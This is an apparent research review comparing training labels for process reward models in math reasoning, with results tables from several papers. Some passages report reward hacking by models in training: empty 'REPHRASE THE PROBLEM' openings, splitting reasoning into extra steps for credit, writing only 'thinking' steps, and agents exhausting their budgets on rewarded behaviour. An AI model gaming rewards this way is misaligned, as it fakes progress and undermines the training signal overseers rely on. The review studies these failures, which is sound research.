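| 4 | 64.8 | 37.9 |
| 5 | 64.9 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 64.5 | 35.6 |
| 7 | 64.6 | 33.6 |
| 8 | 64.4 | 29.5 |

The most lenient rule did best, although requiring two successes worked equally well for error detection. From the most lenient rule to the strictest, best-of-8 accuracy fell by 1.1 points and F1 by more than ten.

The lenient rule labels many repairable errors as correct, but strict rules do more damage on hard problems. If the completer succeeds 40% of the time from a correct step, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 98%, and the chance that all eight succeed is less than one in a thousand. A rule that demands eight successes would therefore mark nearly every step of such a problem as wrong. The researchers also deleted all steps after the first negative label, so one false negative near the start of a solution would remove the rest of it. On these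 data, false negatives apparently did more harm than false positives.

The best cut-off probably depends on the number of rollouts, since one success in 64 is much weaker evidence than one in eight. Cut-offs of one and two successes nearly tied, which suggests that for larger samples a cut-off of around 10% to 25% might work better than "any success". The experiment does not test larger samples or show which cut-off is best for filtered data.

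### Hard labels or soft labels

Three research teams compared hard and soft labels and reached three different conclusions.

| | What the test measured | Training loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Answer selection | Cross-entropy for both | No substantial difference |
| OmegaPRM | Accuracy on single steps | Cross-entropy for both | Soft 70.1%, hard 63.3% |
| Qwen, before filtering | ProcessBench F1 | Cross-entropy for hard, squared error for soft | 40.2 for both |
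| Qwen, after filtering | ProcessBench F1 | Cross-entropy for hard, squared error for soft | Hard 66.5, soft 49.3 |

*Math-Shepherd* gives no figures for its comparison. It suggests that the result arose because the hard labels were already good. Answer selection is also a coarse test, as Qwen's results show, and in the MiPS experiments the winner changed with the rule for combining step scores.

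Qwen's comparison after filtering is the most informative about training targets. Both PRMs were trained on the same 1.5 million solutions, with the same labels for the first error, because a step from which all rollouts fail gets a 0 either way. The labels differed only for the steps before the error, which were correct according to both the judge and the rollouts. One PRM was trained on hard labels, which gave each of these steps a 1, and the other on soft labels, which gave each step the share of its rollouts that succeeded. In effect, the first PRM was trained on correctness and the second on value, with nearly everything else held constant. The PRM trained on correctness scored 17 points higher on ProcessBench and 1.8 points higher in best-of-8.

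This supports Zhang and colleagues' objection that soft labels make right and wrong steps harder to tell apart. They add that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate. However, both measurements give correctness labels an advantage, because ProcessBench tests for correctness directly and the product rule used in best-of-8 suits correctness scores better than value estimates.

The training loss is a remaining confound. Cross-entropy and squared error both reward a model for predicting the average label, so with unlimited data they would lead to the same scores. They differ in how strongly they correct mistakes. Let p be the model's score for a step and y the label. If the score comes from a standard sigmoid output, the correction is proportional to

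- p − y with cross-entropy
- 2(p − y) × p(1 − p) with squared error

For a wrong step that the model scores at 0.95, the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.95 with cross-entropy and 0.09 with squared error. Squared error therefore corrects confident mistakes about a tenth as strongly, which could matter when errors are rare. However, the soft-label PRM also used squared error before filtering, and it tied with the hard-label PRM there. This suggests that the loss was not decisive, although noisy labels may have masked its effect.

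Models can be trained on soft labels with cross-entropy instead of squared error. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) does this with the same 7B Qwen model, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives cross-entropy as the usual loss for both hard and soft labels. *SCOPE* (2025) pairs labels and losses as Qwen did, on the grounds that squared error suits continuous values. Rerunning Qwen's filtered comparison with cross-entropy for both label types would show how much the loss contributed.

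Qwen's paper gives two figures for best-of-8 accuracy with soft labels before filtering, 64.4% in one place and 65.4% in another, and the July version still has both. After filtering, the accuracy is 65.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering helps both types of label, but for soft labels in best-of-8 this is true only if 64.4% is the correct figure.

### Does OmegaPRM's test explain the conflict?

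The OmegaPRM result seems to contradict Qwen's most directly, because both concern judging single steps. Luo and colleagues built a small test set from MATH test problems and measured how accurately their PRMs classified each step as correct or incorrect. They do not state who or what supplied the reference labels, or how many steps the set contained. With 300 steps, for example, each accuracy would have a standard error of almost three points, so a gap of 6.8 points would be suggestive but not conclusive.

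The test labels more likely came from rollouts. The researchers mention no annotators, emphasise that their process needs no human annotation, and elsewhere in the paper use "correctness" for what rollouts measure. If so, the test measured how well each PRM predicted a completer's success, which is a test of value, and the result would be compatible with Qwen's finding that hard labels are better for detecting actual mistakes.

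Soft labels can be the better training signal even for a test based on hard labels, because they are more stable. If the true success rate after a step is 10%, the hard label from eight rollouts has a 57% chance of being 1 and a 43% chance of being 0. The soft label will nearly always be 0.25 or less, and a PRM can learn from this that the step is doubtful.

If people did label the test steps, the two results conflict, but less than they seem to. OmegaPRM's data had not been filtered by a judge, so it should be compared with Qwen's unfiltered data, on which hard and soft labels performed equally well. Luo and colleagues had also removed questions that their model never solved in 32 attempts, which eliminates some of the correct steps with very low soft labels. According to Qwen, such steps are the main problem with soft labels. The disagreement may therefore come from the unknown source of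 the test labels or from the difference in data.

Luo and colleagues tested a third option, in which the PRM learns from pairs of candidate steps that follow the same partial solution. If the success rates after the two steps are p and q, the target probability that the first is better is

½(1 + p − q)

With rates of 0.75 and 0.25, this is 0.75. Both steps start from the same point, so p − q is also the difference in their progress, and the PRM learns which step makes more progress. This method reached 64.2%, close to the score with hard labels. The test did not suit it well, because a PRM trained on comparisons learns which step is better but not what score separates right steps from wrong ones.

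Researchers continued to use soft labels after Qwen's report. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers problems with images, agrees with Zhang and colleagues that rollout scores reflect the difficulty of a problem as well as the quality of a step, but it draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a hard threshold can misrepresent a sound step on a difficult problem, while a soft label preserves the nuance. This is a good argument against strict thresholds but a weaker one against the lenient rule that Qwen recommends. That rule marks a sound step wrong only if every rollout fails, in which case the soft label is also 0.

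## Search and reinforcement learning with value and progress rewards

Best-of-N selection and first-error detection both start from finished solutions. When step scores guide a model as it writes or reward it during training, they also affect which solutions it produces. The choice of training target could therefore matter here even if it makes little difference to ranking finished solutions.

*Math-Shepherd* includes an early experiment with value rewards. Wang and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B reward model on hard rollout labels, then used it to improve two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward at the end of every step. In a comparison run, an ORM gave one reward at the end of the solution. A simpler baseline sampled eight solutions per training question and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. The figures are percentages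 of test problems solved with greedy decoding.

| Training | LLaMA 2 7B, GSM8K | LLaMA 2 7B, MATH | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with the ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with step rewards | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards gave the best result in every column, but their lead over the ORM was only 0.8 to 2.4 points. Most of Mistral's improvement on GSM8K came from reinforcement learning with either reward model. Both reward models were learned, although the training questions had known answers, so a program could have checked the final answers instead. Some of the lead may therefore reflect mistakes by the ORM. The experiment supports rewarding steps, but it doesn't show which target to use because it had no run with correctness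 or progress rewards.

### Why progress might help

Setlur and colleagues questioned value as a reward partly because of small gains like these. According to them, PRMs with automatic labels had improved on ORMs by only one or two points. Their argument for progress starts with beam search.

Suppose the beam has room for two partial solutions. It holds A, with a 0.60 chance of success, and B, with a 0.25 chance. The table shows three possible next steps. The changes of −0.05 and +0.20 come from the paper's example, and the other numbers are invented.

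| Next step | Value before | Value after | Progress | Value + 0.5 × progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.675 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| B1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 | 0.550 |

Ranking by value keeps A1 and A2, so the search abandons B just after its best step. Ranking by value plus half the progress keeps A1 and B1 instead.

This choice is not obviously better. A2 still has a higher chance of success than B1, and if the search ended here and the values were exact, it should keep A2. But the values are the model's chances of success when it continues alone, whereas the search will keep selecting among its steps. Solutions with the same beginning may also fail for the same reason, which makes a beam filled entirely from A riskier than its values indicate. Setlur and colleagues describe the benefit as better exploration, and they accept that ranking by value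 causes no such problem when the beam size is unlimited.

The reward they propose combines both quantities:

reward(t) = Q_base(t) + α × A_prover(t)

Q_base is value under the model being improved, A_prover is progress under the prover, and α is a weight tuned on held-out problems. In the table, the model acts as its own prover. This choice doesn't help in reinforcement learning, where the algorithm already compares each step with the alternatives at the same point, so the A_prover term only makes the update larger.

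GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem and scores each one relative to the group. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that even when GRPO rewards only final answers, it implicitly assigns step rewards whenever several solutions in a group share their first steps. The outcomes of those solutions then serve as rollout results for the shared steps.

A separate prover helps only if its success rate changes from step to step. A very weak prover fails almost everywhere, and a very strong one succeeds even after useless or wrong steps, so both give progress scores near zero. For search, Setlur and colleagues mainly used a "best-of-K" prover, which samples K solutions and succeeds if any of them is right. Its success rate is

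1 − (1 − Q)^K

where Q is the base model's success rate. Take two steps from which the base model succeeds 20% and 10% of the time. With K = 4, the prover succeeds 59% and 34% of the time, so the gap widens from 10 points to 25. With K = 32, the rates are 99.9% and 96.6%, and the gap shrinks to about three points.

The researchers also derive a lower bound on how much one training update improves the model. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the model's possible next steps, and with the average product of the prover's progress and the model's own progress. A useful prover therefore separates the model's steps clearly and doesn't rank them in the opposite order from the model's own progress. It may even be weaker than the model it helps.

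The first test of the idea was a toy problem in which a small network had to write ten-token sequences containing a hidden five-token pattern. Training with a reward only for complete success was ineffective. When the reward also included progress measured under a suitable prover, the network reached 100% accuracy within 350 iterations. Provers that were too weak or too strong did not help.

### Beam search with Gemma models

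For the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. The verifiers that supply the progress term, which they call process advantage verifiers (PAVs), all started from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each base model, the training data contained more than 300,000 partial solutions, with success rates estimated from 20 rollouts.

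During beam search, the base model proposed three next steps for every partial solution in the beam. The search used the combined reward, with a best-of-4 prover, to choose which ones to keep. At the end, it used the predicted value of the last step to choose which finished solution to return.

| Comparison | Result for the combined reward |
|---|---|
| Beam search against best-of-N with an ORM, all three sizes | 8 to 10 points more accurate |
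| Beam search against beam search on value alone, 9B | About 8 times the compute efficiency |
| Reranking 128 finished solutions against an ORM, 9B | About 4 points more accurate |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much compute the method saves compared with an ORM. In the abstract, beam search is 1.5 to 5 times as efficient. In the results section, it is 10 times as efficient for the two smaller models and five times for the largest, measured by the compute needed to match best-of-128 with the ORM. The results section's figures already account for the extra steps that beam search samples.

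The eightfold advantage over value-only search is the most relevant figure for comparing value with progress. If it and the tenfold advantage over the ORM were measured at the same accuracy, value-only search was barely more efficient than best-of-N. With the abstract's figures, it would have been less efficient. The reranking result also suggests that much of the gain comes from using the scores early, since applying them only to finished solutions gave about half of the improvement.

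The choice of prover affected results roughly as the theory predicts. For the 2B model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. Among the Gemma models used as provers, the 9B model was best for the 2B model, and the 27B model was best for the 9B model. For the 27B model, the weaker 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

These experiments do not directly compare training targets, however. With a best-of-K prover, the researchers did not have to train a verifier to predict progress. They trained one to predict the base model's value, used the formula above to calculate the prover's success rate from that prediction, and subtracted the rate before the step from the rate after it. Value-only search and combined search could therefore use the same trained predictions. The difference in efficiency shows that using value predictions differently can help,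 which is a separate question from which labels to train on.

Another test suggests that the progress term partly makes up for errors in the learned values. For the 9B model, the combined reward was more accurate than the predicted value at predicting whether an unfinished solution would succeed, especially in the early steps. This couldn't happen with exact values, because a partial solution's value is by definition its chance of success. Perhaps the verifier's predictions changed too little after each step, and adding the latest change corrected for this.

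### Reinforcement learning with Gemma models

Setlur and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on the 2B and 9B models, after further fine-tuning them on correct solutions. They compared the combined reward with a reward for the final outcome alone. The combined reward improved the 2B model by 11 points and the 9B model by 15, in both cases over seven points more than the outcome reward did. It also reached the same accuracy as the outcome reward with about a sixth of the training samples. The abstract's figures are again slightly lower, with a gain of more than six points over the outcome reward and five to six times the sample efficiency.

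The best weight on progress was much higher in training (5 for the 2B model and 3 for the 9B model) than in beam search (0.5 for both). The original fine-tuned 2B model was the best prover for both sizes, although the models in training outperformed it within a few updates.

The combined reward also preserved more variety in the solutions. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2B model trained on it solved over seven percentage points more of the problems than the outcome-trained model. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned model had before any reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues explain that an outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution, including the good ones, while a progress reward can still encourage the useful steps.

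### Is progress responsible for the gains?

The reward that performed best in these comparisons combines value and progress. The experiments compared it with value alone in search and with outcomes alone in reinforcement learning, but never with progress alone. The seven-point gain in training therefore shows the benefit of adding this step reward to an outcome reward, but not how a well-designed value reward would have performed.

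The theorem about good provers doesn't settle the choice between value and progress either. All possible next steps from the same point share the same starting value, so subtracting it to get progress doesn't change the differences between the steps' values. In the idealised update, which considers every possible step, value and progress under the same prover therefore lead to the same new model. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the choice as a separate question.

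In practice, training uses only a few sampled steps, so the starting value matters. When the researchers replaced the prover's progress with its value, the model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Like the restatement in the age problem, this step earns a high value reward but almost no progress reward. In one example, the model rephrased a question about choosing four committee members out of 25, wrote down a suitable formula and then answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Several runs collapsed in a similar way.

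This is the paper's most direct evidence for progress over value in reinforcement learning, although the paper reports no accuracy figures for it. It shows that a prover's value is a dangerous reward when the model can receive it for an empty step. A different way of combining the step rewards might have avoided the collapse.

Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or incorrect steps to reach an answer, so a reward for correctness could discourage useful exploration. They also note that three earlier studies of reinforcement learning found only small gains from PRMs that predict correctness. But their own experiments don't test whether a good correctness PRM would do worse than theirs. The experiments include no PRM trained on human labels and no test of first-error detection.

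### A correctness PRM in search

Qwen's report on PRMs includes a small search experiment with correctness scores. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate eight candidates for each step and continue from the one the PRM scored highest. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single solution | 57.4 |
| Majority vote over eight | 62.5 |
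| Greedy search with Qwen's 7B PRM | 63.5 |
| Best-of-8 with Qwen's 72B ORM | 66.5 |
| Greedy search with Qwen's 72B PRM | 66.6 |

The larger PRM only matched an ORM that ranked finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because both methods generated about the same amount of text. They also point out that the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer. They think value models suit search particularly well, and that combining the two kinds of score might work better still. They did not run the search with any of the PRMs they had trained on unfiltered rollout labels, so this remains untested.

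The experiment couldn't have distinguished value from progress. All eight candidates continue the same partial solution, so ranking them by value or by progress under the same model gives the same order. The two rankings can differ only when a search keeps several partial solutions, as in the Gemma experiments. Qwen's tie is also hard to compare with Gemma's eight-point gain, because that gain came from a wider search and different models.

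### A later test with agents

*AgentPRM* is the closest later test of combining value and progress. It covers three environments for software agents, who buy products on a simulated shopping site (WebShop), follow instructions in a grid world (BabyAI) and craft Minecraft items (TextCraft). The paper also includes GSM8K.

Unlike the Gemma experiments, this one uses no separate prover and puts progress into the training loss. Let M(t) be the model's score after step t and V(t) the estimated value that serves as its label. The loss for each step is

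½[M(t) − V(t)]² + [(M(t) − M(t−1)) − (V(t) − V(t−1))]²

The first part of the loss penalises errors in value, and the second penalises errors in the change in value from one step to the next. A model that predicted every value label exactly would have zero loss on both, so the target is still value, but training puts extra weight on getting the changes right.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B with the widest beam, which kept eight partial solutions and sampled eight continuations of each. BabyAI is scored by average reward and the others by success rate.

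| Task | ORM | Value only | Value and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| GSM8K | 72.9 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The combined model scored highest on all four tasks, but its lead over the value-only model ranged from 0.7 to 21.5 points. On GSM8K, that lead was 2.2 points, and the ORM was only half a point behind the combined model. The agent tasks have between 90 and 100 test cases each, so small differences on them are weak evidence. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the lead on WebShop fell to five points.

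The value-only baseline was also trained on different labels. Its labels spread an attempt's final reward over the steps, while the combined model's labels drew on that model's own predictions for later steps. In a separate comparison, a model trained on rollout labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*, reached 70.5 on WebShop with the same beam. If that model learned value alone, most of the 21.5-point lead came from better labels.

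Cleaner evidence comes from an ablation in which removing the progress part of the loss from the 3B model's training lowered its results on the agent tasks in both best-of-N and beam search. PPO training on BabyAI and TextCraft was also more stable and reached higher scores with the combined model as the reward than with the baseline reward models. These results support adding progress to value, but they don't test Setlur and colleagues' claim that the prover should be a different model.

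### Correctness rewards in reinforcement learning

A correctness PRM can improve reinforcement learning if training uses it only to locate the first error. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, tried this with Qwen's released 7B PRM. They chose a score threshold of 0.8 on ProcessBench and treated the first step below it as the first error. Their method, VPPO, still gives full reward for a right final answer. If the answer is wrong, it gives partial credit to the steps before the error.

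Suppose a model writes four solutions, of which one is right and three go wrong after a third of their length. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the group average is 0.25. The right solution gets +0.75, and every part of the wrong ones gets −0.25, including the correct beginnings. VPPO gives those beginnings a reward of 0.5, which raises the group average to 0.375. Subtracting this average leaves:

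- +0.625 for the right solution
- +0.125 for the correct beginnings of the wrong solutions
- −0.375 for everything from the first error on

If all four solutions are wrong, the outcome reward provides no signal at all, while VPPO still favours the correct beginnings over the rest.

The researchers found correct beginnings in 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions, and these made up 34% of the solution on average. They also tested whether continuing from such beginnings helped on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition. On eight problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once from a correct beginning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model got 32 new attempts from each beginning and there were up to 32 beginnings per problem, so it could have more than 1,000 extra attempts at a problem.

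The training results are more convincing. The table shows average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem. In the GRPO row, the reward depends only on the final answer. In the next row, the average PRM score is added to this outcome reward. In the row after that, wrong solutions are rewarded according to the share of steps before the first error.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B, non-thinking |
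|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Outcome plus average PRM score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Outcome plus share of correct steps | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, while adding the average PRM score made results worse for all three models, so the way training uses correctness information matters. The two middle methods give one reward to the whole solution, so a correct beginning and the error after it get the same credit. Liu and colleagues also argue that raw PRM scores are hard to interpret, whereas existing benchmarks can check the position of the first error.

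Models trained with VPPO also solved more problems when given many attempts. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the 8B model solved 59.9% at least once in 128 attempts with VPPO, compared with 53.3% with GRPO. The gains for the other two models were 3.5 and 2.5 points. Setlur and colleagues reported a similar benefit from progress rewards, and both methods can encourage good steps in failed solutions.

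The gain in average accuracy is much smaller than the seven points for Gemma, but the experiments differ too much to rank the two targets. Liu and colleagues used newer models and a different algorithm, and they did not test a value or progress PRM. VPPO also omits GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group, so the PRM may not account for the whole gain.

### How models exploit step rewards

In VPPO's first version, the model marked its own steps with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and it learned to split its reasoning into many more steps. Splitting a long step that had an error near its end let the sound part earn credit as separate steps. The researchers fixed this by withholding credit from a stretch of reasoning as long as the question, just before the first error. The model then used far fewer steps and became more accurate.

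The rule for combining rewards can create a similar problem. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write only "thinking" steps and never solve the problem, because training added up the rewards of all later steps. Its method instead credits each step with the lowest reward among that step and those after it. Extra high-scoring steps then add no credit, and the first incorrect step gets the largest penalty. This rule leaves the PRM and its training labels unchanged, so failures with summed rewards are not always evidence against the training target.

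*VeriGate* (2026) attributes the general risk to PRMs being learned models, which can be biased or badly calibrated. A reliable check of the final answer is much harder to exploit. Other researchers therefore limit the influence of step rewards. *ReCode* (2025) counts the reward for good reasoning only if the code passes its tests. This prevents a model from earning reasoning rewards for broken code, but it also gives up rewarding good steps in failed attempts, which is the main benefit of VPPO and progress rewards.

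Another option is to reduce the weight of step rewards over time. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tests this on agents that edit videos, with a judging model that rewards behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on results. With a fixed weight, the step reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after the 30th update. The agents appeared to spend too much of their interaction budget on the rewarded behaviour, and 44.1% of attempts used up that budget before finishing, compared with 0.3% under outcome-only training.

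When the researchers gradually reduced the weight, so that later updates depended on outcomes alone, the average score on three of the four task types was 0.568, close to the 0.559 from outcome-only training. On the fourth, the improvement over the untrained model was 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training.

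## Studies that compare progress, value and combined labels directly

Progress can also serve as a label for finding errors, though Setlur and colleagues did not test this use. A fall in the success rate often indicates an error, but a valid step can also lower the rate. Suppose a completer solves a geometry problem in 12 of 16 rollouts from the current point. One possible next step contains an error, and only 3 of 16 rollouts succeed after it. Another is valid but commits the solution to a long calculation, and 6 of 16 succeed.

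| Next step | Success rate | Hard label | Ratio of new rate to old | Value + 0.8 × progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0.75 → 0.19 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Valid but laborious | 0.75 → 0.38 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.26 |

The hard label is 1 for both steps, because some rollouts recover from the slip. A ratio rule that required a step to keep, say, more than 70% of the previous success rate would catch the slip but also reject the valid step. The last column measures progress with a best-of-4 prover and counts a step as correct if the sum is positive. This rule labels both steps correctly, but it would reject any step that lowered the rate from 0.75 to 0.25 or less, even a valid one.

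### Three labels from the same rollouts

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared these three rules using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote the solutions, and its judge was initialized from the same model. The model divided its reasoning into chunks that each had a single purpose, which cut the number of steps by about a third, and then produced 16 rollouts after every chunk. The 40,000 training problems excluded any that the model solved in all or none of 16 attempts.

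For each rule, the researchers trained two kinds of judge. One is a classifier that outputs only a plus or a minus. The other, StepWiser, writes an analysis of the chunk before giving its verdict, and is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts matching the label. The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Judge | Hard label | Value plus progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B classifier | 27.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
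| 1.5B StepWiser | 36.1 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| 7B classifier | 38.9 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B StepWiser | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60.5 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that relative labels are better throughout, but only the last row clearly supports this, with the two relative labels leading by 8.1 and 6.7 points. The 1.5B StepWiser judges are within 1.4 points of one another, and the ratio label scores lowest among the classifiers at both sizes. The paper's appendix gives different averages for the 7B classifiers, with the hard label ahead at 40.9 and both relative labels at 38.7.

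The ratio label may suit classifiers badly because it is noisy. If a step leaves a success rate of 50% unchanged, two samples of 16 rollouts will give a ratio of 0.7 or less about 17% of the time. They will give a ratio of 0.8 or less, the cut-off for the smaller model, about 28% of the time. The hard label would almost never be wrong in this case. The researchers tried five settings for each of the relative labels but kept the hard label at one success in 16, which favoured the relative labels.

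They then used the judges to guide solutions. The model writes a chunk and, if the judge rejects it, discards it and tries again, up to five times. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500 and 1,000 held-out problems from the training source.

| Judge | No judge | Hard label | Value plus progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B classifier | 31.2 | 33.4 | 33.5 | 35.2 |
| 1.5B StepWiser | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
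| 7B classifier | 57.4 | 59.6 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| 7B StepWiser | 57.4 | 61.9 | 63.2 | 63.3 |

Relative labels beat the hard label in every row, though only by 0.1 to 1.9 points. The 7B classifier with ratio labels was 3.2 points worse than the one with hard labels at finding first errors, yet 1.7 points better at guiding solutions. Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, because the classifiers with relative labels rejected more text and so gave the model more retries. But the 7B StepWiser judge with ratio labels rejected less text than the one with hard labels (295 tokens per solution against 346) and still gave better results.

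In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on solutions the judges picked from a set of correct ones. The choice of label changed the final accuracy by at most half a point.

### Relative progress estimation

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, also used a ratio rule, which they call relative progress estimation:

P(t) = Q(t) / Q(t−1)

A step gets a positive label if P(t) is at least 0.8. Once all rollouts from a step fail, every later step gets a value of 0. The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B's solutions to MATH problems and ran 32 to 128 rollouts per step, with the most on problems the completer rarely solved.

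QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, then checked each step in words and with short Python programs. The researchers kept a solution only if all of its progress labels matched QwQ's verdicts. This consensus filtering removed about 51% of the data. They trained GenPRM on the remaining 23,000 examples, including QwQ's written analyses.

The longer version of the paper, *GenPRM* (2025), gives the 7B model's ProcessBench F1 scores under several labelling rules, with one judgement per step.

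| Rule for a positive label | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rollout succeeds | 72.9 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| Q(t) − Q(t−1) ≥ −0.5 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| P(t) ≥ 0.5 | 75.7 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| P(t) ≥ 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| P(t) ≥ 1.0 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 72.3 |

The chosen rule beats the hard label by 2.0 points, with or without a majority vote over eight judgements. Most of this lead comes from GSM8K, where it is 5.8 points. The lead averages 0.7 points on the other three parts, though the hard label does best on OlympiadBench.

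The geometry example suggests a reason. The completer often repairs errors on easy problems, so hard labels miss them, while a valid step on a hard problem can easily lower the success rate. Requiring that the estimated success rate not fall at all did worse than the hard label, presumably because sampling noise lowers the estimate after nearly half of the steps that leave the true rate unchanged. The 0.8 cut-off was the best of seven relative rules tested on this same benchmark, so some of the 2.0 points may be due to luck.

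The filter makes it hard to learn anything about training targets from this comparison. As with Qwen's filtered data, the surviving labels match the judge's correctness verdicts, whichever rule produced them. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the filtering for each rule. If they did, the rules affected only which solutions stayed in the training set, and the target was always correctness.

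### Correctness and value in one model

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, combined value with correctness instead of progress. Their model, BiRM, has two outputs after each step: an estimate of whether the step is correct, and an estimate of the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. They took the idea from A*, a classic search algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. A partial solution gets the score

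f(t) = g(t) + β × h(t)

where g(t) combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, for example by multiplying them, h(t) is the predicted chance of success, and β is a weight. With β = 1, a partial solution with g = 0.81 and h = 0.30 scores 1.11, while one with g = 0.72 and h = 0.60 scores 1.32. A PRM that judged only correctness would rank them the other way round.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 produced the correctness labels, and the value labels came from eight rollouts per step. Training minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors of the two outputs. The table shows best-of-N accuracy averaged over GSM8K, MATH500 and Gaokao2023, with 128, 256 and 512 candidates per problem. Gaokao2023 contains problems from Chinese college entrance exams and was not part of the training data.

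| Base model | Correctness PRM | PRM with Math-Shepherd labels | BiRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.9 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 | 51.3 | 54.1 |

Training on correctness and training on value give scores within a point of each other, and BiRM, which combines the two, beats both by 1.1 to 2.8 points. The two larger gains in the abstract come from different base models. One is a 3.1-point lead over the correctness PRM on Gaokao2023, using Qwen2.5 7B and 512 candidates. With 128 candidates, the lead was 1.9 points. The other is a 3.8-point lead in beam search on MATH500, using Llama 3.1 8B and 100 samples. With Qwen2.5 7B, that lead was 1.8 points. The beam search experiment has no value-only baseline, so value alone might have done as well as the combination.

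Chen and colleagues also found a sign that the two targets complement each other in error detection. On PRMBench, the correctness PRM detected errors better in early steps and a value model did better in later ones, while BiRM beat both throughout. The value model probably does better in later steps because a rollout from a late step has less work left and is less likely to fail for reasons unrelated to that step.

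However, some of BiRM's gain may come from averaging two imperfect scores. When the researchers applied the same formula to two existing RLHFlow models, a PRM trained on rollouts and an ORM, best-of-256 accuracy rose from 56.6% with the PRM alone to 57.8%. Neither of those models learned from correctness labels. A test with two correctness models, or two value models, would show how much a second score helps even when it is the same kind as the first.

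### Labels from answer probabilities

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* compares value labels with two alternatives on the same 80,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd data. The value label is the share of eight Qwen3 8B rollouts that succeed. The progress baseline, which follows a proposal by Setlur and colleagues, adds to the value label a weighted change in a smaller prover's success rate, so it combines value and progress.

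The paper's own label needs no rollouts. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the right answer and to four wrong ones, with and without the step:

label = change in log p(right answer) − average change in log p(wrong answer)

If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves the probability of each wrong one, the label is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. The researchers rescale these labels to between 0 and 1 for training. Like progress, the label measures the change a step makes, but in answer probabilities instead of success rates. A merged version uses rollout value for the first step, where the new label is noisiest.

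All the PRMs below started from Qwen3 4B and used the same cross-entropy loss.

| Label | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench | Best-of-8, MATH500 | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 | 1.00 |
| Value plus progress | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 1.17 |
| Contrastive | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0.16 |
| Contrastive, merged | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4 | 0.30 |

Adding progress to value raised F1 by 8.9 points but improved answer selection by only 1.8 points, or nine problems. The contrastive label scored much higher than the progress baseline on PRMBench but two points lower on ProcessBench, where the merged version only matched the baseline.

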